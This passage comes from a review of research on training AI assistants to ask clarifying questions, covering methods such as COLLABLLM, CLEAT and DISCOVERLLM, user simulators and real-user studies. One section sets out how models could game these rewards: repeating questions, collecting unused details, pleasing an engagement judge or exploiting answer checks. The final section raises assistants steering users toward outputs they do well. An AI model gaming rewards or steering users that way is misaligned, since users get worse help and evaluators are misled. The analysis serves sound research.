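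With nine questions per task, the full method found 27% of the hidden wishes, and the next best method found 18%. (Judging by how the figures change with the number of questions, the paper swaps the definitions of the two percentages.) Results improved up to nine questions and declined slightly at twelve. Since the number of questions is fixed, the agent doesn't learn when to stop asking.

The reports improved too. With OpenAI's research system, the overall score on DeepResearch Bench was 36.6 with no questions, 40.3 with the system's own clarifying questions and 44.9 with *IntentRL*'s. But Luo and colleagues took some of the hidden wishes from the benchmark's marking criteria, so the agent was partly asking what the report would be marked on. The gains were smaller on PDR-Bench, which uses profiles of real people. With Qwen's research system, *IntentRL*'s questions raised the personalization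 score from 5.73 to 6.17, and *COLLABLLM*'s raised it nearly as much, to 6.11.

### Rewarding the rest of the conversation

Wu and colleagues designed *COLLABLLM* to correct the problem that Herlihy and colleagues saw in training on single replies. If *t* is the conversation up to and including the model's reply, *t*′ is what follows and *g* is the user's goal, the reward for the reply is

$$\text{MR} = \mathbb{E}_{t'}\big[R^*(t, t' \mid g)\big]$$

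$$R^* = \text{task score} - \min(\lambda \times \text{tokens},\, 1) + \text{judge's rating}$$

The task score measures the result, such as whether a program passes its tests. The middle term penalizes long conversations. For documents, λ is 0.0001, so 2,000 tokens lower the reward by 0.2. For code and maths, λ is 0.0005, so 2,000 tokens lower it by 1. The last term is a language model's rating, from 0 to 1, of qualities such as engagement.

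*COLLABLLM* estimates a reply's expected value by simulating three continuations, each up to two turns long, and averaging their rewards. In one example, a user wants a function that splits a text file into words. One reply supplies code that also converts everything to lower case and removes common words, which the user didn't request. The other asks about the user's preferences. A judge of immediate helpfulness rates the code higher. A test of the result gives both replies zero, because the code is wrong and the question contains no code. With two more simulated turns, the question leads to a correct program and earns the higher reward.

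*COLLABLLM* is also one of the few methods here that have been tested with real users. Wu and colleagues recruited 201 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement. Each worked with one of three assistants: the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B, the same model instructed to ask questions, or the trained version. With the trained version, 57% of participants rated their document 9 or 10 out of 10, compared with 39% for the ordinary model. Satisfaction rose by 17.6%. Participants also spent 10.4% less time than with the ordinary model and 15.6% less than with the model instructed to ask questions.

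This is good evidence that people liked working with the trained assistant, but the set-up suited an assistant that asks questions. Before the conversation, participants had to answer at least six planning questions about their topic in writing, so they had probably already thought about what they wanted. They also had to exchange at least eight messages with the assistant, so the ordinary model couldn't save time by finishing early. Participants rated their own documents, and no outside judge assessed them.

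Participants praised the trained assistant for making them think of new things, but some complained that it asked for information they had already provided. It also asked needless questions in a test on short stories. After training on code, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16%, but also on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%.

### Comparing a question with carrying on

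A good result after a question doesn't prove that the question helped, because the assistant might have done just as well without it. In October 2026, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, proposed measuring the difference directly. If *h* is the conversation so far, *z* is something the agent could ask about and π is the agent's current way of behaving, the value of asking is

$$g_\pi(h,z) = Q^\pi(h,z) - V^\pi(h)$$

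*Q* is the expected result if the agent asks about *z* now, and *V* is the expected result if it carries on as it normally would, which may include asking later. Howard's value of information assumes that the decision-maker uses the answer as well as possible, whereas this version depends on what the agent would actually do with it.

In the earlier example, asking how long the teacher's plan should be was worth 0.14 to an assistant that misread one reply in five and 0.28 to one that always understood her, so training the assistant to read her replies correctly would double the value of asking. But if training also teaches it to ask about length without prompting, that value falls to zero, because carrying on leads to the same result. The right value to learn therefore changes as the assistant improves.

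*CLEAT* trains two models together, an agent and a small controller. From a given point in a conversation, the agent plays out the rest of the task several times with the same hidden goal, sometimes after asking a chosen question and sometimes without asking it. The controller learns from the difference in results to predict which questions are worth asking, and the agent learns from the results themselves. The controller then picks which questions to try in the next round. After training, the system asks the question with the highest predicted value if that value is above zero.

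The experiments also compare different rewards on the same model, Qwen3-4B. Here are four of the ten tests:

| Training | Travel planning | Retail service | Spotting incomplete instructions | Questions with missing facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7 | 20.9 | 65.7 | 38.7 |
| Reward for information | 43.8 | 18.0 | 66.7 | 42.9 |
| Reward for the final result (GRPO) | 42.3 | 27.5 | 66.1 | 39.7 |
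| Imitating examples | 50.5 | 26.8 | 77.5 | 43.9 |
| *CLEAT* | 63.7 | 32.5 | 84.0 | 48.4 |

Rewarding information or the final result alone worked worse than imitation on three of these four tests. *CLEAT* had the highest average on all ten tests, but on some of the others its lead was under a point, well within the variation between runs.

*CLEAT*'s advantage comes partly from which questions the agent tries during training. Choosing them by predicted information gain gave worse results than choosing them by predicted value in all six tests that compared the two. In two customer-service tests, it was also worse than using no guidance, possibly because informative questions used up turns the agent needed for the work. Freezing the controller after its initial training also lowered scores, by 1.3 to 6.7 points, which supports the idea that a question's value changes during training.

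Even the trained agent obtained every required fact on only 35% of the questions with missing facts, although it answered 48% of them correctly.

### Predicting what the user will say

An assistant can sometimes predict a user's reply instead of waiting for it. *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (Zeng, Das and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to do this. In each turn, the model asks a question, writes a draft or submits its last draft as final. Before showing a draft, it predicts what the user would say about it. If the prediction contains signs of dissatisfaction, such as "wrong" or "could you", the model revises the draft, up to three times.

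The model first learns to predict a simulated user's replies to its drafts. The user responds to the drafts the model shows and, after the conversation, to the ones it discarded. Reinforcement learning then rewards the task score minus 0.01 times a measure of the user's effort, which runs from 0 to 1. The penalty is tiny, but GRPO compares four conversations about the same task, so if all four succeed equally well, the one that required the least effort from the user still ranks highest.

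| Version of Qwen3-8B | Maths | Code | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 69.1 | 34.0 | 13.7 |
| Ordinary GRPO with the same reward | 74.1 | 48.9 | 17.9 |
| Full method without prediction training | 77.8 | 47.0 | 18.0 |
| Full method | 79.6 | 51.1 | 19.1 |
| Full method without the effort penalty | 82.2 | 54.4 | 19.2 |

The writing score measures overlap with a reference article. The code scores have standard errors of about three points, so the gain over ordinary GRPO on code could easily be chance. Learning to predict replies raised the score in every comparison and meant users had to write 8% fewer replies on code and 17% fewer on writing.

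On the writing tasks, the model trained with ordinary GRPO always wrote one draft and stopped, although its reward would have counted any improvement from a conversation. A reward for the final result doesn't help a model that never tries asking. The full method's prompt offers asking as an explicit choice, and the model asked in a third of its decisions on writing and 3% on code. On maths, where the problems were complete, it stopped asking altogether.

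When Zeng and colleagues changed the training to keep the model's choices more varied, the model asked more questions and scored lower in all three areas. This is weak evidence against asking more, because the change also affected the model's other choices and the writing score fell by only 0.3 points.

Prediction can't replace asking when the assistant can't foresee the answer. It might anticipate that the teacher will find a plan too long, but it can't tell from her prompt that she wants pop-up quizzes. Zeng and colleagues accept that guessing in such cases would make the assistant overconfident, and that it should ask instead.

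### How a model could score well without helping

Rewards based on more of the later conversation are closer to what users want, but they take more compute and make it harder to tell which question improved the result.

| What earns the reward | How a question gets credit | Simulation needed | How to score well without helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any hidden sentence (Huang and colleagues) | Immediately, by itself | One check per question | Ask for the same thing again |
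| New details (DialogGRPO, *IntentRL*) | By itself, plus a look ahead in DialogGRPO | Mostly before training for DialogGRPO | Collect details that don't affect the work |
| The later conversation (*COLLABLLM*) | By the average of three short futures | Up to six extra turns per reply | Please the judge of engagement |
| The final result (*CLEAT*, *Collaborative Theory of Mind*) | By comparison with carrying on, or shared across the conversation | At least four complete continuations or conversations | Exploit the way the result is scored |

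One of DialogGRPO's example conversations shows how a model can collect details without using them. A user wants short-term stocks for next Monday. The model asks whether they want recommendations or analysis, how much risk they will accept, and whether they are a private investor. It then advises them to look at leading companies in popular sectors and limit their losses, and says it can't name specific stocks. It could have given nearly all of this advice without the last two answers. The look-ahead term doesn't prevent this, because coverage measures whether the answer reflects the user's details, not whether it helps the user.

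*COLLABLLM* uses a rating of engagement in its training reward and a similar rating in its tests. Under the judge's instructions, an assistant that "asks all relevant questions" gets top marks. The reported 46.3% improvement in interactivity therefore mainly shows that the model learned what its reward encouraged. The user study is better evidence that users welcomed the behaviour.

Scoring the final result doesn't remove the problem either. In *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, a maths conversation ends in success as soon as a message the user sees contains the correct answer. The simulated user objects to wrong answers, so a model can have up to four attempts. A person who doesn't know the answer couldn't tell the model which attempt was correct.

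*CLEAT* comes closest to measuring whether a question helped, but it also depends most heavily on simulation. It has to return the same user to the same point in the conversation several times to compare what happens with and without the question, whereas a real teacher would remember that the assistant had already asked.

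## Do the gains hold with real users, who may not know what they want?

The most direct evidence comes from M R and colleagues, who tested the same trained assistant first with simulated users and then with people. They started with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and 290 of their masked photograph descriptions, each with 1 to 15 details hidden. During training, the assistant asked one question for each hidden detail, and its reward was the share of hidden details it recovered.

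They trained one version with a patient simulated user, who answers every question, and another with an impatient one, who may stop at any point. If the assistant can ask up to *B* questions, the chance that the impatient user answers at most *b* of them is

$$\Pr(p \le b) = \left(\frac{b}{B}\right)^{1.5}$$

With ten questions allowed, this user has a 35% chance of giving up after five or fewer. The table shows the share of hidden details that each version recovered on 78 new photographs. The two figures marked "about" follow from the gains that M R and colleagues report.

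| Test condition | Untrained | Trained with patient users | Trained with impatient users |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions allowed | 14.8% | 13.6% | 18.2% |
| One question per hidden detail, patient user | 27.7% | 78.2% | 76.4% |
| One question per hidden detail, impatient user | about 28% | 69.1% | 65.9% |
| Assistant decides when to stop, impatient user | about 13% | 61.9% | 57.7% |

Training made almost no difference when the assistant couldn't ask questions, so it learned how to ask rather than how to guess. The untrained model recovered as much from impatient users as from patient ones, which suggests its later questions added nothing.

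The trained assistants were less good at deciding when to stop asking questions, which they had never practised because the number of questions was fixed throughout training. When they could choose when to stop, they asked fewer questions and recovered 7 to 13 points less than when they had to ask one question per detail.

Training with impatient users gave no clear advantage, even when the test users were impatient too. M R and colleagues had hoped it would teach the assistant to ask the most valuable questions first. One likely reason it didn't is that the reward counted every detail equally, so the assistant earned no extra reward for asking about the horse and buggy before the weathering.

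The trained assistants also asked longer questions, by 22 to 37 words on average, and got longer answers. In the tests where the assistant decided when to stop, training raised recovery by 45 to 58 points. Adjusting for the number and length of the messages reduced this gain to 6 to 17 points. Much of the gain was therefore associated with longer conversations, although a question that draws out more details will also get a longer answer.

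### The same assistant with 76 people

M R and colleagues preregistered a study with 76 participants, who completed 456 rounds. Each person did three rounds with the untrained model and three with the version trained on patient users. In each round, the participant looked at a photograph, requested a picture to match it, and answered questions until they wanted to stop, up to a limit of 15. An image generator then made the picture from the assistant's description. The hidden information was whatever the participant had left out, since nobody masked anything this time.

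| Average per round | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words in questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Time | 8 min 54 s | 7 min 20 s |
| Gain in the description's similarity to the reference description | 0.018 | 0.035 |
| Gain in the picture's similarity to the photograph | 0.009 | 0.016 |

The gains are relative to the participant's own first request. They are based on similarity scores between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text or image, and a score of 1 is a perfect match. The trained assistant's advantage was clearest in rounds with three to five answers. There was no significant difference in rounds with one answer or none, as one would expect if the benefit came from the conversation.

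This is good evidence that the improvement in questions carried over to people. The improvement in the pictures is harder to judge, because a difference of 0.007 in similarity might not be visible. M R and colleagues acknowledge that higher scores don't establish that users were more satisfied.

The effect on participants' effort is also mixed. They answered fewer questions, but each question was about 21 words longer and each answer about 17 words longer, so they read and wrote 37% more. M R and colleagues suggest that people stop when they feel they have conveyed enough, but some may have stopped sooner because the questions were more work. Rounds with the trained model were a minute and a half shorter, but part of that may have been less waiting, because the untrained model generated twice as many tokens, mostly in reasoning that participants didn't see.

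The comparison also required the untrained model to ask a question every turn, although it rarely asks unless told to. The study therefore shows that training improved the questions, but not that the trained assistant asks at the right times or that asking works better than writing a good description straight away.

Participants could look at the photograph throughout, so they could find the right answer to any question about its contents. Most writers have no such reference. The teacher, for example, has no finished lesson plan to consult when the assistant asks how the last ten minutes should go.

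### How simulated users differ from people

Simulated users are easier to work with than people in several ways. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 airline and shopping tasks, then compared them with 31 language models playing the same role with the same service agent. They scored how closely the models matched people on an index from 0 to 100, which combined measures of style, information sharing, clarification, reactions to mistakes, success rates and ratings. The best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other.

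The simulators tended to give all their information at the start and rarely sounded unsure. When the agent made a mistake, they changed course without objecting, whereas people pushed back. Agents succeeded more often with simulated customers than with real people. The simulators also rated agents too generously; GPT-5.1 overrated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the scale. More capable models were not reliably more realistic.

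The simulated users in experiments with masked prompts don't volunteer everything at the start, but they can usually answer whatever the assistant asks. Even the people in Zhou and colleagues' study were playing customers from written instructions, so the index may understate how much simulated users differ from people with real problems.

Simulated users can also be too good at spotting the assistant's mistakes. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) compares real users' next messages in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT models, with simulated messages at the same points. How much real users pushed back depended on whether the assistant challenged or endorsed a view they had stated. The main GPT simulator changed its behaviour far less and tended to repeat its request. Its objections depended more on whether the assistant was wrong, and it corrected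 the view it was supposed to hold. A second GPT simulator and two Claude simulators came closer to real users. A simulated teacher of this kind would catch an arithmetic error in the lesson plan that a real teacher might miss, so guessing and waiting for corrections would look like a safer strategy for an assistant than it is.

These differences can affect what an assistant learns. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small assistant in the same way, changing only the simulated user. One simulator was a language model told to play a user, and another was the same model after further training on messages people wrote in WildChat. In a study with 283 people, participants preferred the assistant trained with the role-playing model to the original assistant 51% of the time, no better than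 chance. They preferred the assistant trained with the WildChat simulator to the original 58% of the time.

Suh and colleagues explain this by treating the user as the source of transitions in the assistant's environment. A role-player's replies are predictable, so the assistant practises on a narrow range of conversations. Real users skip steps, rephrase things confusingly and get frustrated. On a separate test built from real conversations, the realistic simulator's advantage was largest in creative writing, where the assistant trained with it scored 12.9 points higher on the checklist. There was no significant difference in maths or code. A larger role-player model did not help, but a larger realistic simulator did.

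It is hard to tell in advance which simulator will train a better assistant. Suh and colleagues based their realistic simulator on UserLM, but in Zhou and colleagues' index, UserLM-8B scored 62.0, below GPT-4o-mini's 72.1. The tasks differ (playing a customer from instructions versus continuing an open conversation), but a simulator that does well on one measure of realism may train an assistant poorly.

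M R and colleagues also used a role-playing simulated user, yet their assistant did improve with people. Their simulator had the narrower job of reporting whether a written description mentioned something, which leaves less room for unrealistic behaviour. Suh and colleagues' simulator had to hold the whole conversation, including deciding what to ask for next.

Researchers are also trying to make user simulators more realistic. *MIMESIS* (2026) trains them on 13 kinds of user behaviour, which raised one measure of their quality from 73.9 to 80.2. The simulators still cooperated in neutral scenarios, so the training had not simply made them difficult.

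### How much does omitted information explain?

People leave out important information even when they have all of it in front of them. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK written descriptions of medical problems, such as a sudden severe headache. Participants had to name possible conditions and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some could consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly web searches.

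When the models read the full descriptions themselves, they named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, which was worse than the control group. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time, and people using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

It would be easy to blame the whole loss on patients who leave out their symptoms, but the transcripts don't support this:

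| Stage | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model names a relevant condition from the full description | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% | 94.9% |
| Model names one during the conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% | 68.6% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The first drop is 26 points and the second is at least 34, so at most about 44% of the loss occurred before the model had named a relevant condition. Omitted information can explain only part of that 44%, because some models misread what users told them and some users asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause. The second drop happened after a relevant condition had appeared in the conversation. Omissions may have contributed to it indirectly, since a model with few facts may also list wrong conditions that make the right one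 harder to spot, but Bean and colleagues don't separate out this effect.

Bean and colleagues also read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Users added symptoms later in seven of those 16 but not in the other nine, which are 30% of the conversations read. This is close to the 26-point drop, but the sample is small, and Bean and colleagues don't report how many of those nine conversations failed.

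Better questions could therefore have recovered some of the lost accuracy, but perhaps less than half. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions in the participants' final answers, 39% were correct, so participants could barely pick out the correct suggestions. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask more questions or give clearer explanations.

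Simulated patients would not have revealed the problem. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with GPT-4o, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and its results on each medical case were unrelated to how well people did on the same case.

### Wishes that form in response to a draft

The photograph and the medical descriptions gave participants something fixed to report. *DISCOVERLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies users who have no such reference, even in their heads. In its example, a person asks for an essay about a hard lesson. The first draft sounds too neutral, so they ask for "a unique tone", but when the assistant asks what kind, they don't know. They find a very emotional draft too much and a toned-down one too distant, and only then realise that they want an essay that is restrained but still personally revealing.

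Kim and colleagues describe this with sets. Let *D*ₜ be the wishes that the user is aware of at turn *t*, and *N*(*D*ₜ) the more specific wishes that they could form next. If *r*ₜ is the assistant's reply, then

$$D_{t+1} = D_t \cup \{\, d \in N(D_t) : \varphi(r_t, d) = 1 \,\}$$

Here φ equals 1 if the reply names the wish *d* in a question or includes it in a draft. The user can talk only about wishes in *D*ₜ.

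Suppose the teacher knows she wants something harder for her quickest pupils but hasn't thought of a puzzle with several right answers, which she would like. If the assistant asks "How hard should it be?", she will say "I'm not sure". She will recognize what she wants if the assistant asks whether a puzzle with several answers would suit them, or shows her a draft that contains one. A draft with a different kind of puzzle may also help, because people learn what they want partly by seeing what they don't want. In the simulation, these near misses add up until the user becomes vaguely, then fully, aware of a wish.

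Kim and colleagues build a simulated user from a finished story, article or drawing. They list its features and have a language model arrange them in a tree from general to specific. "Includes an animal" might lead to "includes a pet", then "includes a cat". The assistant earns one point for each wish the user becomes aware of and loses up to one point for a long reply.

On creative writing, training raised Qwen3-8B's discovery score, which measures the share of wishes discovered in five turns, from 35% to 45%. Telling the untrained model to help users explore raised the score to 39%. The final stories improved less, meeting 30% of the most specific wishes before training and 34% after. With Llama 3.1 8B, the same instruction lowered the discovery score because the model mostly asked questions that the simulated user couldn't answer. *COLLABLLM*, which learned to ask such questions, also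 did slightly worse than ordinary Llama.

These results depend heavily on the simulated user, which Kim and colleagues designed so that open questions fail. They show which assistant does better with users like this, but not how many real users are like this.

A study with 75 people provides some evidence that the approach works outside the simulation. Each person wrote a story, poem or essay with untrained Qwen, the instructed version or the trained one. Participants who used the trained assistant were more satisfied on average and spent less time. But 84% of them rated the interaction 8 or more out of 10, compared with 80% of those who used the untrained one, a difference of one person if the three groups were equal in size. Some participants felt that the trained assistant had anticipated what they wanted, while others found its options overwhelming or rather standardised.

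Kim and colleagues assume that people add wishes but never abandon them. They checked all 75 conversations and found a genuine change of mind in only four. The assumption therefore seems reasonable for short, low-stakes tasks like these, which took about 15 minutes. It's less safe for a plan that a teacher works on for a week and shows to colleagues.

### What people do after the first draft

People often revise their requests in ordinary use, but usage records don't show why. In *Prototypical Human-AI Collaboration Behaviors from LLM-Assisted Writing in the Wild*, Mysore, Das and colleagues (2025) studied about 250,000 writing sessions from Microsoft's Bing Copilot and 68,000 from WildChat. They used GPT-4o to classify each message after the original request. Restating the request and adding to it were among the most common follow-ups, and each appeared in roughly 18% to 30% of sessions.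 People also asked questions about the text, requested more versions, and changed its style or content.

People behaved differently depending on what they were writing. Those who wanted something catchy, such as a product name or an email subject, tended to ask for more options. In one session, someone selling handmade shoes got one subject line and asked for ten others. This fits the idea that some people choose by looking at options, since it is hard to describe the perfect subject line in advance.

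People working on CVs, cover letters and personal emails tended to add content. Mysore and colleagues read many of these sessions and found that the additions were overwhelmingly facts that only the user was likely to know, such as their skills or a personal story. These missing facts are much more like the details masked from prompts in earlier experiments, and an assistant could have asked for them at the start.

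People also used the assistant to find out what a document should contain. One user who was writing a review of an internship received a draft, then asked what else they could add under areas for improvement. If the assistant had first asked which areas to include, it would have been asking the user for the ideas they wanted help with.

Users said outright that they liked or disliked a draft in only about 1% to 5% of sessions. An assistant that learns from reactions therefore has to interpret less direct evidence, such as a request for a shorter version.

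We can't tell from the logs whether someone who restated a request had changed their mind, worded the request badly or received a poor answer, and Mysore and colleagues had no access to the users to ask them. They also kept only sessions with at least two user messages, so the data exclude everyone who accepted the first draft or gave up after it.

### When the request itself changes

Some changes in what a user wants are easy to recognise because the user announces them. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) tests models on three such changes. The user can reveal a further detail, revise an earlier one ("make that Brooklyn, not New York"), or switch to a related task, such as booking a table after finding a restaurant.

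Each conversation was built backwards from an existing test problem. By the last turn, the user wants exactly what that problem requires, so the original answer key still applies. A language model invented the earlier tasks and the earlier versions of the details. The table shows GPT-5.5's accuracy when each type of change happened twice.

| Conversation | Maths | Database queries | Web research | Fixing code |
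|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in one message | 99% | 80% | 65% | 86% |
| Details revealed gradually | 96% | 76% | 46% | 80% |
| Details revised | 97% | 77% | 61% | 90% |
| Task switched | 88% | 65% | 62% | 82% |
| All three | 81% | 71% | 57% | 80% |

Revising a detail did little harm, so current models can mostly replace an old fact with a new one. Switching tasks did more harm in maths and database queries, where the model had to keep some facts and discard others. Some results for web research and code don't follow the expected order, perhaps because the tests used only 100 web research problems and 50 code problems.

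Models struggle partly because they lose track of what the user now wants. After two task switches in maths conversations, the older GPT-5.1 described the current request correctly 82% of the time, compared with 96% after two revisions. Models also struggle to act on the current request, even when they are told what it is. When Tack and colleagues restated the user's current wishes in full at every turn, GPT-5.5's accuracy on database queries after task switches rose from 65% to 75%, still below 80%.

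The users in this test follow a script, and their wishes change at the same points whatever the assistant does. The assistant can't prevent a change by asking a good question or cause one by showing a draft. The test can therefore check whether a model updates its belief, but not whether it can help someone make up their mind. None of the tasks involve writing a document.

### What changes in the POMDP

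If the user's wishes are fixed, a clear answer stays good for the whole conversation. If they can change, the assistant's confidence should fade. Suppose the assistant is 90% sure that the teacher wants graded activities, and there is a 10% chance in each turn that she changes her mind, in either direction. Before it hears anything new, its belief *b* becomes

$$b' = 0.9\,b + 0.1\,(1-b)$$

After one turn the assistant should be 82% sure, after two 76%, and after five 63%. These figures come from the sum over transitions in Kaelbling and colleagues' update, which wasn't needed earlier because the teacher's wishes didn't change.

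If what users want changes during a conversation, asking them the same question twice is no longer a mistake. After a long conversation, a quick check before the final version could be worthwhile, although *IntentRL*'s penalty for repeated questions would discourage it. What users know can also change, and *KnowSim* (2026) simulates users who learn from the assistant during the conversation.

In *DISCOVERLLM*, the hidden state consists of a tree of the user's wishes and how much of that tree the user is aware of. The tree never changes because it comes from a finished work, but the user becomes aware of more of it when the assistant brings up the right thing. An ideal output therefore exists from the start, though the user can't yet describe it. In POMDP terms, a draft changes the state and also produces a more informative observation.

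A user's uncertainty about what they want affects whether the assistant should ask a question or show samples. Suppose the teacher isn't sure which of two challenge activities would suit her class, and the assistant considers them equally likely. As before, the right choice is worth 1 and the wrong one 0.3. If the assistant asks her in the abstract, she can say little, so following her answer gives the right activity only 60% of the time. If it shows her a sample of each, she chooses the right one 90% of the time. Reading the samples takes more effort than answering the question, so it lowers the result by 0.15 rather than 0.10.

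| What the assistant does | Chance of the right activity | Expected result | After subtracting effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks one itself | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Asks which kind she wants | 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Shows a sample of each | 0.9 | 0.93 | 0.78 |

With these made-up numbers, the question is worse than guessing, and the samples are clearly worth the extra reading. A draft may also prompt the teacher to react to something the assistant never thought to ask about. That can add a possibility to the list, which Bayes' rule can't do by itself.

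An assistant learns more by asking a question than by showing a draft when the user knows a fact that the assistant lacks and the draft would hide the gap. If the assistant invents a price for the museum coach, the teacher may not notice, but she could easily give the price if asked. Showing options also requires a user who can judge them. The teacher can judge which activity suits her class, but the participants in the medical study couldn't reliably tell which suggested conditions were right.

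The problem is harder when the conversation creates the wish. The teacher may have had no leaning towards puzzles until the assistant showed her one, and she might have been just as happy with a card game if she had seen that first. To calculate the value of information, we compare results for a given wish θ, but here θ depends on what the assistant chose to show. Kim and colleagues leave this case out, since their assistant can only bring up wishes that the user was already disposed to have. They accept that the assistant would have more influence over people who start with no direction at all.

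Training on the user's final satisfaction could then reward an assistant for steering people towards whatever it does well. Kim and colleagues also cite research showing that people find it hard to move away from a complete, polished result after seeing it. An assistant that writes good quizzes and poor puzzles might show the teacher one finished plan full of quizzes, and she might sincerely approve of it. We wouldn't know from her approval whether she would have preferred the puzzles. Two or three rough sketches would give her more of a choice if they really differed, but participants in the *DISCOVERLLM* study felt that they did not always differ.
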